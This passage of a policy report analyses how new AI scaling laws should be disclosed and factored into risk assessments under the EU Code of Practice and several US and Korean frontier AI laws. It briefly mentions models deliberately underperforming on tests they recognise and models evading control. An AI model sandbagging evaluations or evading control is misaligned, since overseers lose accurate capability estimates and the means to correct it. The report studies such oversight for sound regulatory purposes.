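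Measure 7.5 is also poorly suited to findings that further scaling will bring little improvement. If a company finds that its RL curve has flattened and that ten times more compute will barely help, the finding does not suggest a way to improve capabilities. The measure's main sentence might cover such a finding, but its examples would not prompt a company to report it. The AI Office would still benefit from knowing, because it could otherwise spend its limited time preparing for progress that is unlikely to come.

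### Why a regulator would want to know

A scaling law found by one company is evidence about what its rivals will soon be able to do. DeepSeek published a reasoning model and its training recipe four months after OpenAI released o1. If a regulator had known of OpenAI's results before o1's release, it could have asked other companies what they expected from similar training and prepared tests with larger token budgets.

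The AI Office also receives reports from several companies, which normally cannot see each other's reports. If three of them independently report similar gains from the same input, the effect is probably not a quirk of one company's code or data. If only one finds a gain, the AI Office has a reason to ask how robust the result is.

The AI Office can act on what it learns because the Code requires signatories to take into account relevant information it sends them when they identify a model's risks. It could, for example, warn all signatories that tests with small token budgets now seriously underestimate cyber skills, without having to reveal which company's report prompted the warning. Early notice would also help the Commission revise the compute threshold, which takes months.

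Without such reports, regulators may learn of important developments late. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press. Companies are legally required to report serious incidents, and outsiders often notice them. An unpublished scaling law has no victims and leaves little public trace, so the Commission would probably learn of it even later.

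The chairs of the Code's safety chapter made a related argument for a foresight unit, saying that the AI Office's staff were too few and too busy with urgent deadlines to follow the frontier. The unit would consist of people with a strong record of technical work on advanced models. It could compare scaling laws across companies and work out which risk assessments they affect. Measure 7.5 would be much less useful without someone to do this, because a description of a scaling curve is of little use to readers who cannot judge how well the curve fits the data.

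### Secrecy, leaks and workload

Companies have good commercial reasons to object. A better way to use compute can be worth more than any single model, because the company can reuse it. Even partial information can help a competitor. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, but Ord still used the charts to estimate how quickly its methods improved. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's assessment on similar grounds.

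A leak could also make dangerous capabilities more widely available. Unlike a stolen model, a stolen method may be usable to improve many models, including those whose parameters anyone can download. A skilled team may need only a short description of the method, and nobody can take that back once it has leaked. An office that collected such descriptions from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies.

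The Code relies mainly on confidentiality to protect the scaling laws that companies report. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions, so they cannot withhold a scaling law just because it is a trade secret. The AI Office must handle this information under Article 78 of the Act, which requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Companies can send the reports through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies.

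Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but need not include the Measure 7.5 information. The first draft instead called for companies to publish their reports and redact only what would substantially increase risk or do disproportionate commercial harm.

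These rules address the objection about publication better than the one about theft, because a duty of confidentiality does not stop a hacker or a careless official. The AI Office's guidance could also reveal what companies have reported. If it told every company to test its models with ten times as many tokens, a perceptive researcher might guess that a newly reported scaling law was the reason.

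Reports to the AI Office could leak, and a leak would do more damage the longer the company could otherwise have kept its method secret. If rivals are likely to make the same discovery within a few months, a leak would speed up its spread only a little, while those months could be very useful for preparing tests. The short gap between o1 and R1 supports the view that rivals catch up quickly, but such comparisons leave out methods that rivals have never matched. A company can also reduce the danger by reporting what its method achieves but not how to reproduce it.

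Even with confidentiality, vague duties and scarce staff would remain problems. Without a definition of "material", a cautious company might report every promising curve, while another reports nothing. The AI Office could receive hundreds of pages from the first and have no easy way to tell that the second had left something out. The chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, with 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also urged the Commission to pay more and recruit faster, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done. A standard one-page format for scaling laws would reduce the work for both companies and the AI Office, and it would cost far less than hiring.

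### What a useful disclosure would contain

The Code calls for a "description" but does not specify what it should contain. In the following invented example, a company has improved its agents by training them in more varied software environments.

| What to report | Invented example | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The number of different environments used in RL, with model size and RL compute held constant | Total FLOP would not reveal the gain |
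| Range tested | 100 to 10,000 environments, using two sizes of model | Predictions far beyond this range are less reliable |
| Fit and error | Success rose from 20% to 60%, or about 6 points per doubling; results up to 5,000 environments predicted the result at 10,000 to within 2 points | A successful prediction is better evidence than a close fit to known results |
| Tasks | Coding and office software; no cyberattack tasks | The effect on dangerous capabilities still needs testing |
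| Cost | 1% of pre-training compute, with no change in the cost of each answer | Many other developers could afford the method |
| Existing models | A week of further training raised last year's model from 18% to 45% | Models already on the market may need new tests |

With this information, the AI Office could estimate how much the method might improve capabilities and decide which tests to request. It would not need to know how the company built its environments, which is probably the most valuable secret. The company would still reveal that variety in environments is worth pursuing, which could help a competitor.

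The range and the error need particular care. A straight line rising 6 points per doubling would take success from 60% to 100% in fewer than seven more doublings, and an S-curve would flatten sooner. The company should therefore say which curves it tried and whether the data can distinguish between them. It should also mention failed runs, because otherwise the AI Office might see only the best of twenty experiments.

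If the company expresses the result as a compute-equivalent gain, it should say whether it started from the compute spent on the old method or the new one. In the comparison of transformers and LSTMs, that choice alone changed the gain by a factor of more than four.

Most of this information should already exist, because a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on a scaling law will normally have measured the inputs, the range and the cost. Testing the effect on dangerous capabilities may require new work, but the company can say that it has not yet done this.

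### How the AI Office can check

No company appears to have published a disclosure made under Measure 7.5. Signatories can report to the AI Office without publishing anything, so the lack of published disclosures is only weak evidence of non-compliance. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies have reported any scaling laws, or how useful their descriptions were.

The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office some outside help, and the Commission has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Panel members may recognise signs of a new method before the AI Office does. But the panel's formal alerts concern particular models, so they are less suited to a discovery that nobody has used yet.

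Employees are another possible source, and may be the AI Office's only one when a company deliberately leaves a discovery out of its report. The chairs had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel with clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. Verdict reports that the Commission has introduced a confidential whistleblower tool.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can also require a provider to supply documents and any further information needed to show that it complies with its obligations (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This power also covers providers that have not signed the Code. The AI Office could therefore ask every provider of a model with systemic risk whether it has found a new way to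 improve capabilities since its last report, as long as the Office could explain how the answer bears on the provider's obligations.

The first requests, in late August 2026, had other purposes. One set concerned security, external testing and post-release monitoring of models, and the other copyright and training data summaries. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission contacted more than thirty companies without naming them. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies.

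On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ECO, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests. None of the reported questions concerned scaling laws, although the one about models becoming harder to monitor, mentioned in Uuk's newsletter, is close to the third example in Measure 7.5.

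If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for failings such as inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

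The AI Office can check some scaling laws much more easily than others. For a law about inference compute, it can run the finished model with several token budgets and compare the results with the company's curve. AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, so a hundred attempts would cost around $1,000. A law about training is harder to check because the finished model provides only one point on the curve. The AI Office would also need versions of the model that the company saved during training, or results from its smaller models.

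The AI Office could also look for models that perform much better than expected from their reported training compute. A large gap would be a good reason to send the company a specific question. It would not prove that the company had hidden a scaling law, since companies also differ in their data and skill, as the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 suggests.

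## Using a new scaling law in a provider's risk assessment

A company that finds a new scaling law has to redo its own risk assessment as well as report the discovery. Suppose a company learns that a new kind of reinforcement learning, combined with longer attempts at each task, improves its models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. It has one model on the market and a larger one in training, and the method works on both. A model reaches the company's next risk tier for cyber offence if it completes a simulated attack on a company network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. Before the discovery, the company expected to have such a model in 20 months. At the growth rates used earlier, it should now expect to have one in 10 months.

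### From a research result to new risk scenarios

Under Measure 3.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories gather "model-independent information" about each risk, meaning data and research that aren't tied to one model but help in assessing several. One suggested method is to forecast trends in algorithmic efficiency and compute use, so a scaling law clearly counts as such information. A company that reads about a new scaling law has to consider it no matter who found it, even if it was a rival.

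Under Measure 2.1, the company uses this information when it lists the risks its model might pose. The list always includes the four specified risks, such as cyber offence, but the company can add others after a discovery. If the new method lets agents do much of the work of a research team, the list might now need to include risks to economic security or risks from concentration of power, which are both examples in the Code. Under one of the chapter's recitals, signatories should take extrapolations of research trends into account when they identify risks, so the company shouldn't wait until it has a finished model.

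The discovery probably matters more for the scenarios that Measure 2.2 requires for each risk. In the company's old cyber scenario, a skilled criminal asked the model for help with separate steps of an attack. With the new method, someone with little skill could leave several hundred agents running for a weekend. The company now has to test complete attacks, and it may need different safeguards. A filter that checks each request for signs of hacking could miss an attack divided into thousands of harmless-looking steps. A limit on how much compute a new customer can use would at least slow the attack.

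### A new date for the next tier

Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate in its Framework, for every risk that has tiers, when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must also state the assumptions and uncertainties behind each estimate. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. If the company thinks the new method is worth between 3 and 30 times the compute, it could replace "about 20 months" with "5 to 15 months". It should also state that this assumes the gain it measured on other tasks carries over to cyberattacks.

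The Framework also has to describe which safeguards each tier requires, and these take time to build. Suppose the next tier requires much stronger protection against theft of the model, which would take 12 months to put in place. If the tier is 20 months away, the company could start in eight months. If it is 10 months away, the company should have started two months ago, and now has to do the work faster, delay the model or release it in a more limited form.

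After release, signatories must use their best efforts to gather information relevant to these dates. The most useful information is probably their own forecasting record. If each new model reaches the forecast level a month or two early, the remaining dates are probably too late as well.

### Trigger points for lighter tests

Full evaluations are slow, so Measure 1.2 also calls for lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points throughout a model's life. The company chooses the trigger points and justifies them in its Framework. It can define them by time, training compute, inference compute, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model. If a light test gives a worrying result, the company has to look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

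A trigger based on raw training compute could miss the discovery in the example, because RL may add only a few percent to the total. The first company frameworks used effective compute instead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) all called for new tests when effective compute had grown by a set factor. The last two columns of the table apply these rules to the earlier example, in which effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

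| Company | Original rule for new tests | Time for effective compute to grow this much | Number of such steps in a tenfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | 3 months | 3.3 |
| Anthropic | 4 times, and every 3 months | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 8 months | 1.3 |

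All three rules would have required new tests after the discovery if the company had measured the gain correctly. But a company has to infer effective compute from test results, so it would need to run some tests before it could tell whether a rule required more. The estimate can also depend on the subject tested. A method equivalent to ten times the compute in mathematics may be equivalent to only three times in cyber offence, which is below the factor that Anthropic or Google DeepMind used.

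Later versions relied less on a fixed factor. OpenAI's April 2025 revision tied testing to systems that substantially advanced the frontier, and Google DeepMind turned to early-warning tests with an alert threshold. Anthropic first lengthened its interval from three months to six, and by 2026 it was assessing its models in the Risk Reports that METR has reviewed. These approaches depend more directly on a model's capabilities, which tiers also measure. They work less well if a new method raises capabilities sharply between rounds of tests.

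The Code's list of trigger points is not exhaustive, so a company could make the discovery itself a trigger, as OpenAI's first framework did. In the example, the company might run a quick set of cyber tests as soon as an experiment suggested a threefold gain, and again each time it tripled the number of tokens a model may use. This would take few resources and would not require an exact estimate of the gain.

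### Testing with enough inference compute

For a full assessment, Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations that show what the model can really do. The company must use at least state-of-the-art methods, which can include more compute at inference, better software around the model and further training. It must at least match the skill and resources of the attackers in its scenarios, and the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to have. It must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately does badly because it recognises a test.

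The old token budget is therefore too small if the new scaling law shows that performance keeps rising beyond it. Raising the budget need not cost much compared with training. AISI paid about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 200 attempts with a limit ten times as high might cost about $20,000. Time may be the harder constraint. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but a team that has to learn a new method and run much longer attempts could need more.

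A determined attacker can still make far more attempts than an evaluator. The Code describes a criminal group, for the purposes of its security rules, of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That description concerns people who want to steal a model, but a company could use it as a rough guide to those who might misuse one. If such a group spent a tenth of its budget on inference, it could afford roughly 10,000 attempts at AISI's price per attempt.

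Suppose the model fails all 200 of the company's attempts. The true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence, and at that rate an attacker with 10,000 attempts would succeed about 150 times. Even a success rate of 0.1% would give about ten successes. Defenders of real networks notice failures, so an attacker couldn't make thousands of attempts there, but could practise on a copy. The company should therefore measure success on separate steps as well.

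It is less obvious whether the company must test a version trained with its new method if it doesn't intend to release one. The Code defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", which suggests that the company should, at least if a short training run is enough to produce that version. The test version would be more dangerous, and the company would have to protect it as carefully as the model it sells. But if the company skipped the test, it would release a model without knowing how capable its own method could make it.

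### Probability and severity

Next, under Measure 3.3, the company models the pathways by which the new capability could lead to a harmful scenario. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the scenario's probability and severity. Higher test scores affect only part of this calculation.

For example, the company might have assumed that 40 groups a year would attempt serious attacks with its model, each with a 5% chance of success, and so expected two to succeed. New tests with the larger budget raise the estimated chance to 20%, which gives eight successful attacks. If cheaper attacks bring in three times as many groups, the number rises to 24. If defenders also use similar models to fix their weaknesses and halve the attackers' chances, it falls to 12. The company has measured only the change from 5% to 20%, and only in a simulation.

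The Code lets companies express their estimates as numbers, as words such as "moderate", or as a matrix that combines a level of probability with a level of severity. Broad categories can hide the effect of a discovery. If a company calls any event with less than a 10% chance in a year "unlikely", an event whose probability rises from 2% to 8% stays in that category even though its probability has quadrupled. A company that uses a matrix should therefore report how far the risk has moved within its category.

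### Setting a safety margin from past errors

Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that did not bring out a model's full capability, and for safeguards that may fail. The Code also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company could base the margin partly on errors in its own past assessments.

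One way to do this is to retest older models. In the invented record below, the company tested three models on its simulated attack at release and again six months later with better software and larger budgets. The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate. Doubling the odds of success always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, whether the success rate goes from 1% to 2% or from 33% to 50%.

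| Model | Success rate at release | Success rate six months later | Rise in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 35% | 0.77 |
| B | 30% | 48% | 0.77 |
| C | 10% | 22% | 0.93 |

The tier begins at a success rate of 50%, where the log-odds are zero. Subtracting the largest past rise, 0.93, gives log-odds of −0.93, or a success rate of 28%. The company would treat a new model as having reached the tier if it succeeded in at least 28% of its attempts at release, because such a model might reach 50% within six months.

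Three models are a short record. If the next rise comes from the same distribution as n earlier ones, the chance that it exceeds all of them is 1 / (n + 1). That is 25% after three models and 5% after 19, and no company has 19 recent models that it has tested in comparable ways. A new scaling law also undermines the assumption that the next rise will resemble the earlier ones. The company can partly correct for this by applying the new method to its older models. If the method multiplies their odds of success by six, the cautious threshold falls from 28% to about 14%. But if the company already used the method when testing the new model, this correction would count the same gain twice.

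The forecast date also needs a margin. The company expected the tier to require 100 times its original effective compute. If past estimates of this kind have been too high by a factor of about three, the true multiple could be 30. The tenfold gain would leave only a threefold increase, which takes about five months at the example's growth rates.

Published forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Chinchilla's MMLU score came more than a year before forecasters expected it. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. An error like the second would put the tier 11 to 14 months away instead of 10. For deciding when to prepare safeguards, forecasting a capability too late is the more serious error, because a missing safeguard can allow serious harm, while preparing one early costs money. But if the margin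 is so wide that a company's warnings come a year early every time, its managers will probably stop acting on them.

One could object that all of this arithmetic makes weak evidence look more precise than it is. A manager who sees a threshold of 28% may feel safe at 27%, even though a few different retests would have produced another threshold. A company under pressure to release a model could also choose the growth rate or the earlier models that give the answer it wants. The problem is worse for risks with less developed tests, such as harmful manipulation.

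Two analysts may agree that a tier will arrive "soon" when one means five months and the other fifteen. A number lets others check afterwards who was right, and the company needs that record to set its next margin. These calculations are probably best used to set a range and see which assumption affects it most, with the company fixing its method before it sees the new model's results. Estimates of test scores and dates deserve more trust than estimates of total expected harm, which depend on guesses about attackers.

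### Acting before the risk becomes unacceptable

A risk can still be acceptable after a model reaches a higher tier if the company has strong enough safeguards ready. Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also act beforehand if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. It may have to strengthen its safeguards, restrict access, hold back the release or withdraw a model already on the market.

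The Code does not define "soon", and the time needed to build safeguards seems a better guide than a fixed number of months. In the example, the tier is ten months away and the security work takes twelve, so the company should start now. If the work took two months, the company could reasonably gather more evidence first. The AI Office could clarify the term without rewriting the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office may issue guidance on concepts in the Code and will review the text at least every two years.

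The company has the most options with the larger model in training, because it can still change the training plan or keep the model for limited internal use. It can also restrict access to the model already on the market, as long as it hasn't published the parameters. Once anyone can download a model, the company can't take it back, and others who discover or steal the new method can apply it to that model. When deciding whether to publish parameters, the company therefore needs to leave a safety margin for methods that nobody has found yet.

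Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider going further when a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. The reasoning is that one more model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. If several companies discover a new scaling law at about the same time, or it spreads among them, they could approach the same tier within months, and each could cite another as its reason to proceed.

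The AI Office told signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that strict requirements for evidence and procedure apply. This caution makes sense because otherwise the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. Two models with the same dangerous ability can also do more harm than one, for instance if they have different weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

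### When the Framework and Model Report have to change

Measure 1.3 requires a company to assess its Framework every 12 months after a model's release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the Framework is no longer adequate. Under the Code, these grounds include a material change in model development, if the change could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable, and a model whose capabilities have changed materially or are likely to. The discovery in the example would probably qualify on both grounds, because the security work won't be ready in time. A company whose safeguards were already strong enough for the next tier would have less reason to assess its Framework early.

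The assessment looks at how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. The Model Report looks ahead six months, under Measure 7.3. Moving the tier from 20 months away to 10 therefore brings it into one outlook but not the other:

| Estimated time to the tier | Within the Framework assessment's 12 months? | Within the Model Report's 6 months? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 months, before the discovery | No | No |
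| 10 months, after a tenfold gain | Yes | No |
| 5 months, after a tenfold gain and with the margin for forecast error | Yes | Yes |

An AI Office official who read only the Model Report might see no sign that the company expected to reach the tier. But if the report's development plans included the new method, the official would have reason to check the dates in the Framework. The company must give the AI Office access to an updated Framework within five business days of approving it, and must explain in a changelog what changed and why.

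The Model Report for the model already on the market may also need an update. Measure 7.6 requires one if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, and it gives more inference compute and further post-training as examples. Applying the company's method to this model would change its capabilities. An update may be due even if the company does nothing, because users who learn about the benefit of longer attempts could get more from the same model. The Code's examples also include developments that make earlier evaluations less representative of real-world use.

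Companies can prepare for this when they write the original report. Measure 7.2 asks them to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. One such condition could be the discovery of a method that gives at least a threefold gain on cyber tasks, or of a token budget beyond which the model starts to complete whole attacks. Staff would then know which discoveries require a new assessment and would have less room to argue about it during a launch.

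A scaling law can also affect older models. The Code reduces some duties for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", often an earlier model that has already been through the full process. If the new method makes the earlier model much more dangerous than the company had thought, that model may no longer serve as a reference. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped for the newer one.

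### Dates in company frameworks

None of the three early frameworks gave an estimated date for its company's next level of danger. The Code now requires such dates, and METR's (2025) template Framework, based mainly on the Code, has a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers". In a November version, also from METR (2025), the company compares its test results with the tiers and judges its safeguards against the measured risk before proceeding.

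The public may never see the dates, because the Code limits the duty to publish Frameworks in much the same way as it does for Model Reports. The AI Office gets the unredacted version, so a company may have estimated the dates even if its public Framework omits them. But without the dates, outsiders cannot check the forecasts later, and those checks are how a company would gain credibility for its safety margin.

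Signing the Code also does not guarantee a good assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with varied outside testers. The index gave failing overall grades to DeepSeek and to xAI and Mistral, which had both signed the safety chapter. Overall grades don't show how well xAI or Mistral forecasts its next tier. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its practices fit the Code.

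### Pooling forecasts across companies

A company's forecast is limited by what it knows about its own methods. On 27 March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, considered pooling the companies' forecasts in anonymised form. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the aim as an overall industry view of when AI systems might reach higher levels of capability. The Code already required companies to estimate these dates and allowed them to use estimates produced with other providers, but the plan to combine the companies' estimates was new. CADE's account of the July meeting does not mention pooled forecasts, and there seems to have been no public decision since.

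The way the Taskforce combined the forecasts would matter a great deal after a discovery. Suppose five companies expect to reach a similar tier in 16, 18, 20, 22 and 26 months, a median of 20. The third company then finds its tenfold gain and cuts its estimate to 10. The median falls only to 18 months, while the earliest estimate falls from 16 to 10. Publishing the median alone would hide most of this change. If the Taskforce published the earliest estimate, the change would be visible, but every competitor would also learn that someone had found something.

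There are so few companies that people in the industry could probably guess which one had changed its forecast, even if the estimates were anonymous. The AI Office could avoid this by collecting the estimates itself and publishing only a broad range, perhaps after a delay. It already receives the unredacted Frameworks, so it would not need to ask companies for much more confidential information.

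The companies would also have to forecast the same thing. Each sets its own tiers, and one company's tier for cyber offence might require a model to carry out a complete attack while another's requires it to give useful help to an expert. Averaging the forecast dates for these two tiers would be meaningless. A pooled forecast needs a shared reference point, such as a 50% success rate on a named simulation with a stated token budget. Companies could keep their own tiers and also forecast when models will reach the shared reference point.

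For a regulator, the most useful result may be the chance that at least one company reaches the shared level. If each of five companies gives itself a 20% chance of doing so within a year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The true figure would probably be lower, because companies copy each other's methods and rely on much of the same public data, so their chances are not independent. It could still be far above any single company's estimate, so low forecasts from individual companies should not reassure the AI Office.

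Outside panels already pool forecasts about AI. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public about catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and government restrictions on model releases. Such a panel has less reason to bias its answers than a company that wants to postpone expensive safeguards, but its members usually don't know about unpublished scaling laws. The AI Office could ask both the panel and the company about the same capability to see where they disagree. A company that expected much faster progress than the panel could then explain why confidentially.

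## Scaling laws in other frontier AI regimes

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not mention scaling laws. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses 10^26. A developer that found a better way to turn compute into capability would not have to report it to any of the three states, although the states might learn of some of the consequences.

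### Where the 10^26 figure came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about their plans to train very large models, how they protected the models' parameters, and how the models did in adversarial tests. Until the Commerce Department settled on a technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished its rules.

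The states kept the order's compute threshold and its wording. Because the threshold includes integer operations, a developer can't get below it by training in an integer format. But the states dropped the requirement that companies report before training, which was the order's most useful feature for a forecaster.

### Five questions about four laws

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

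| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions |
| Does post-training count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, since the threshold is for cumulative compute |
| Must developers forecast capabilities? | No | No | No | Apparently not |
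| Must they disclose a discovery? | No, but the Office of Emergency Services gets risk summaries | No, but an office in the Department of Financial Services gets risk summaries and can add reporting duties | No, but the state emergency agency gets risk summaries | Apparently not, but operators report to the science ministry on safety |
| Does it cover models used only inside the company? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
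| Who updates the definition? | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, after advice in a yearly report from 2028 | The legislature, after advice in a yearly report from 2029 | The government, by decree and ministerial notice |

### What falls under the state thresholds

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification toward its threshold (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). If a developer pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, adding a few percent more for RL would keep the total below the threshold. If the developer used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, the total would be 1.6 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

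The definition excludes inference compute and has no provision for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover some distilled models. It also required a model's training compute to cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version follows California's definition and has neither provision.

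A threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss even a leading model. If Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 is right, a model like it would not be a "frontier model" under any of the three states' laws. The laws would still cover its developer if the company had trained or started to train another model above the threshold, but the company could release this model without publishing the risk summaries required for a frontier model.

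California's legislature knew that the threshold might miss dangerous models. It wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### How a state might learn of a discovery

The heavier duties in the state laws apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and decide on safeguards. Unlike the EU's Code, the laws don't require them to estimate when a model will reach the next threshold.

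Suppose such a company discovers in January that a new training method improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. Its engineers are using a model trained with the method by March, and the company releases it in October. The framework has to cover the risks of using frontier models internally, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months. California might therefore learn in June, four months before the release, that the company has a riskier model. The summary would probably not explain the method, because the law doesn't require it to. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

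Catastrophic risk has a narrow definition here. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. A method that made a model much more helpful to human hackers could fall outside the definition if the humans stayed in charge.

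Two other provisions could force some disclosure. A framework must describe any criteria that trigger an update, and a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. If a company committed in its framework to retest its models after any threefold gain in efficiency, that commitment would be enforceable, which also gives companies a good reason to leave it out. The laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule if it published a reassuring assessment while knowing that an unreported method had made the assessment obsolete, unless it could show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

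Employees are a less likely source than they might seem, because the new whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who finds a new scaling law usually has a different job and would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

### New York's rules and Illinois' audits

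New York has the easiest way to add a reporting duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking power as broad. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the department's new office to consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Once the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the office could start drafting a rule, without a new statute, that requires large developers to describe new scaling laws in confidence, much as the EU's Code does. The office would need staff who can judge a scaling curve, and the Act provides money for them by having large developers share the office's costs.

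The office's rulemaking power probably does not extend to the 10^26 threshold, which is set by statute. The office could ask covered companies for more, but it could not extend the rules to a developer whose efficient model stays below the threshold. The Act also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

Illinois added an audit requirement, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may insist that auditors read documents on its premises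 and take no notes. After the audit, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

An auditor could see internal evidence of a discovery that no official has seen, but the audit checks whether the company complied with its framework. If the framework promises new tests after a threefold gain, the auditor can look for such a gain in the company's records and check whether the tests took place. Without such a promise, the auditor has little to compare the records with. Audits are also annual, so an auditor might not see evidence of a discovery made the week after an audit for almost a year. The audits may still improve the frameworks, because a vague promise looks worse once an outsider has to report on whether the company kept it.

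The penalties are small compared with the value of a new method. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### South Korea's decree

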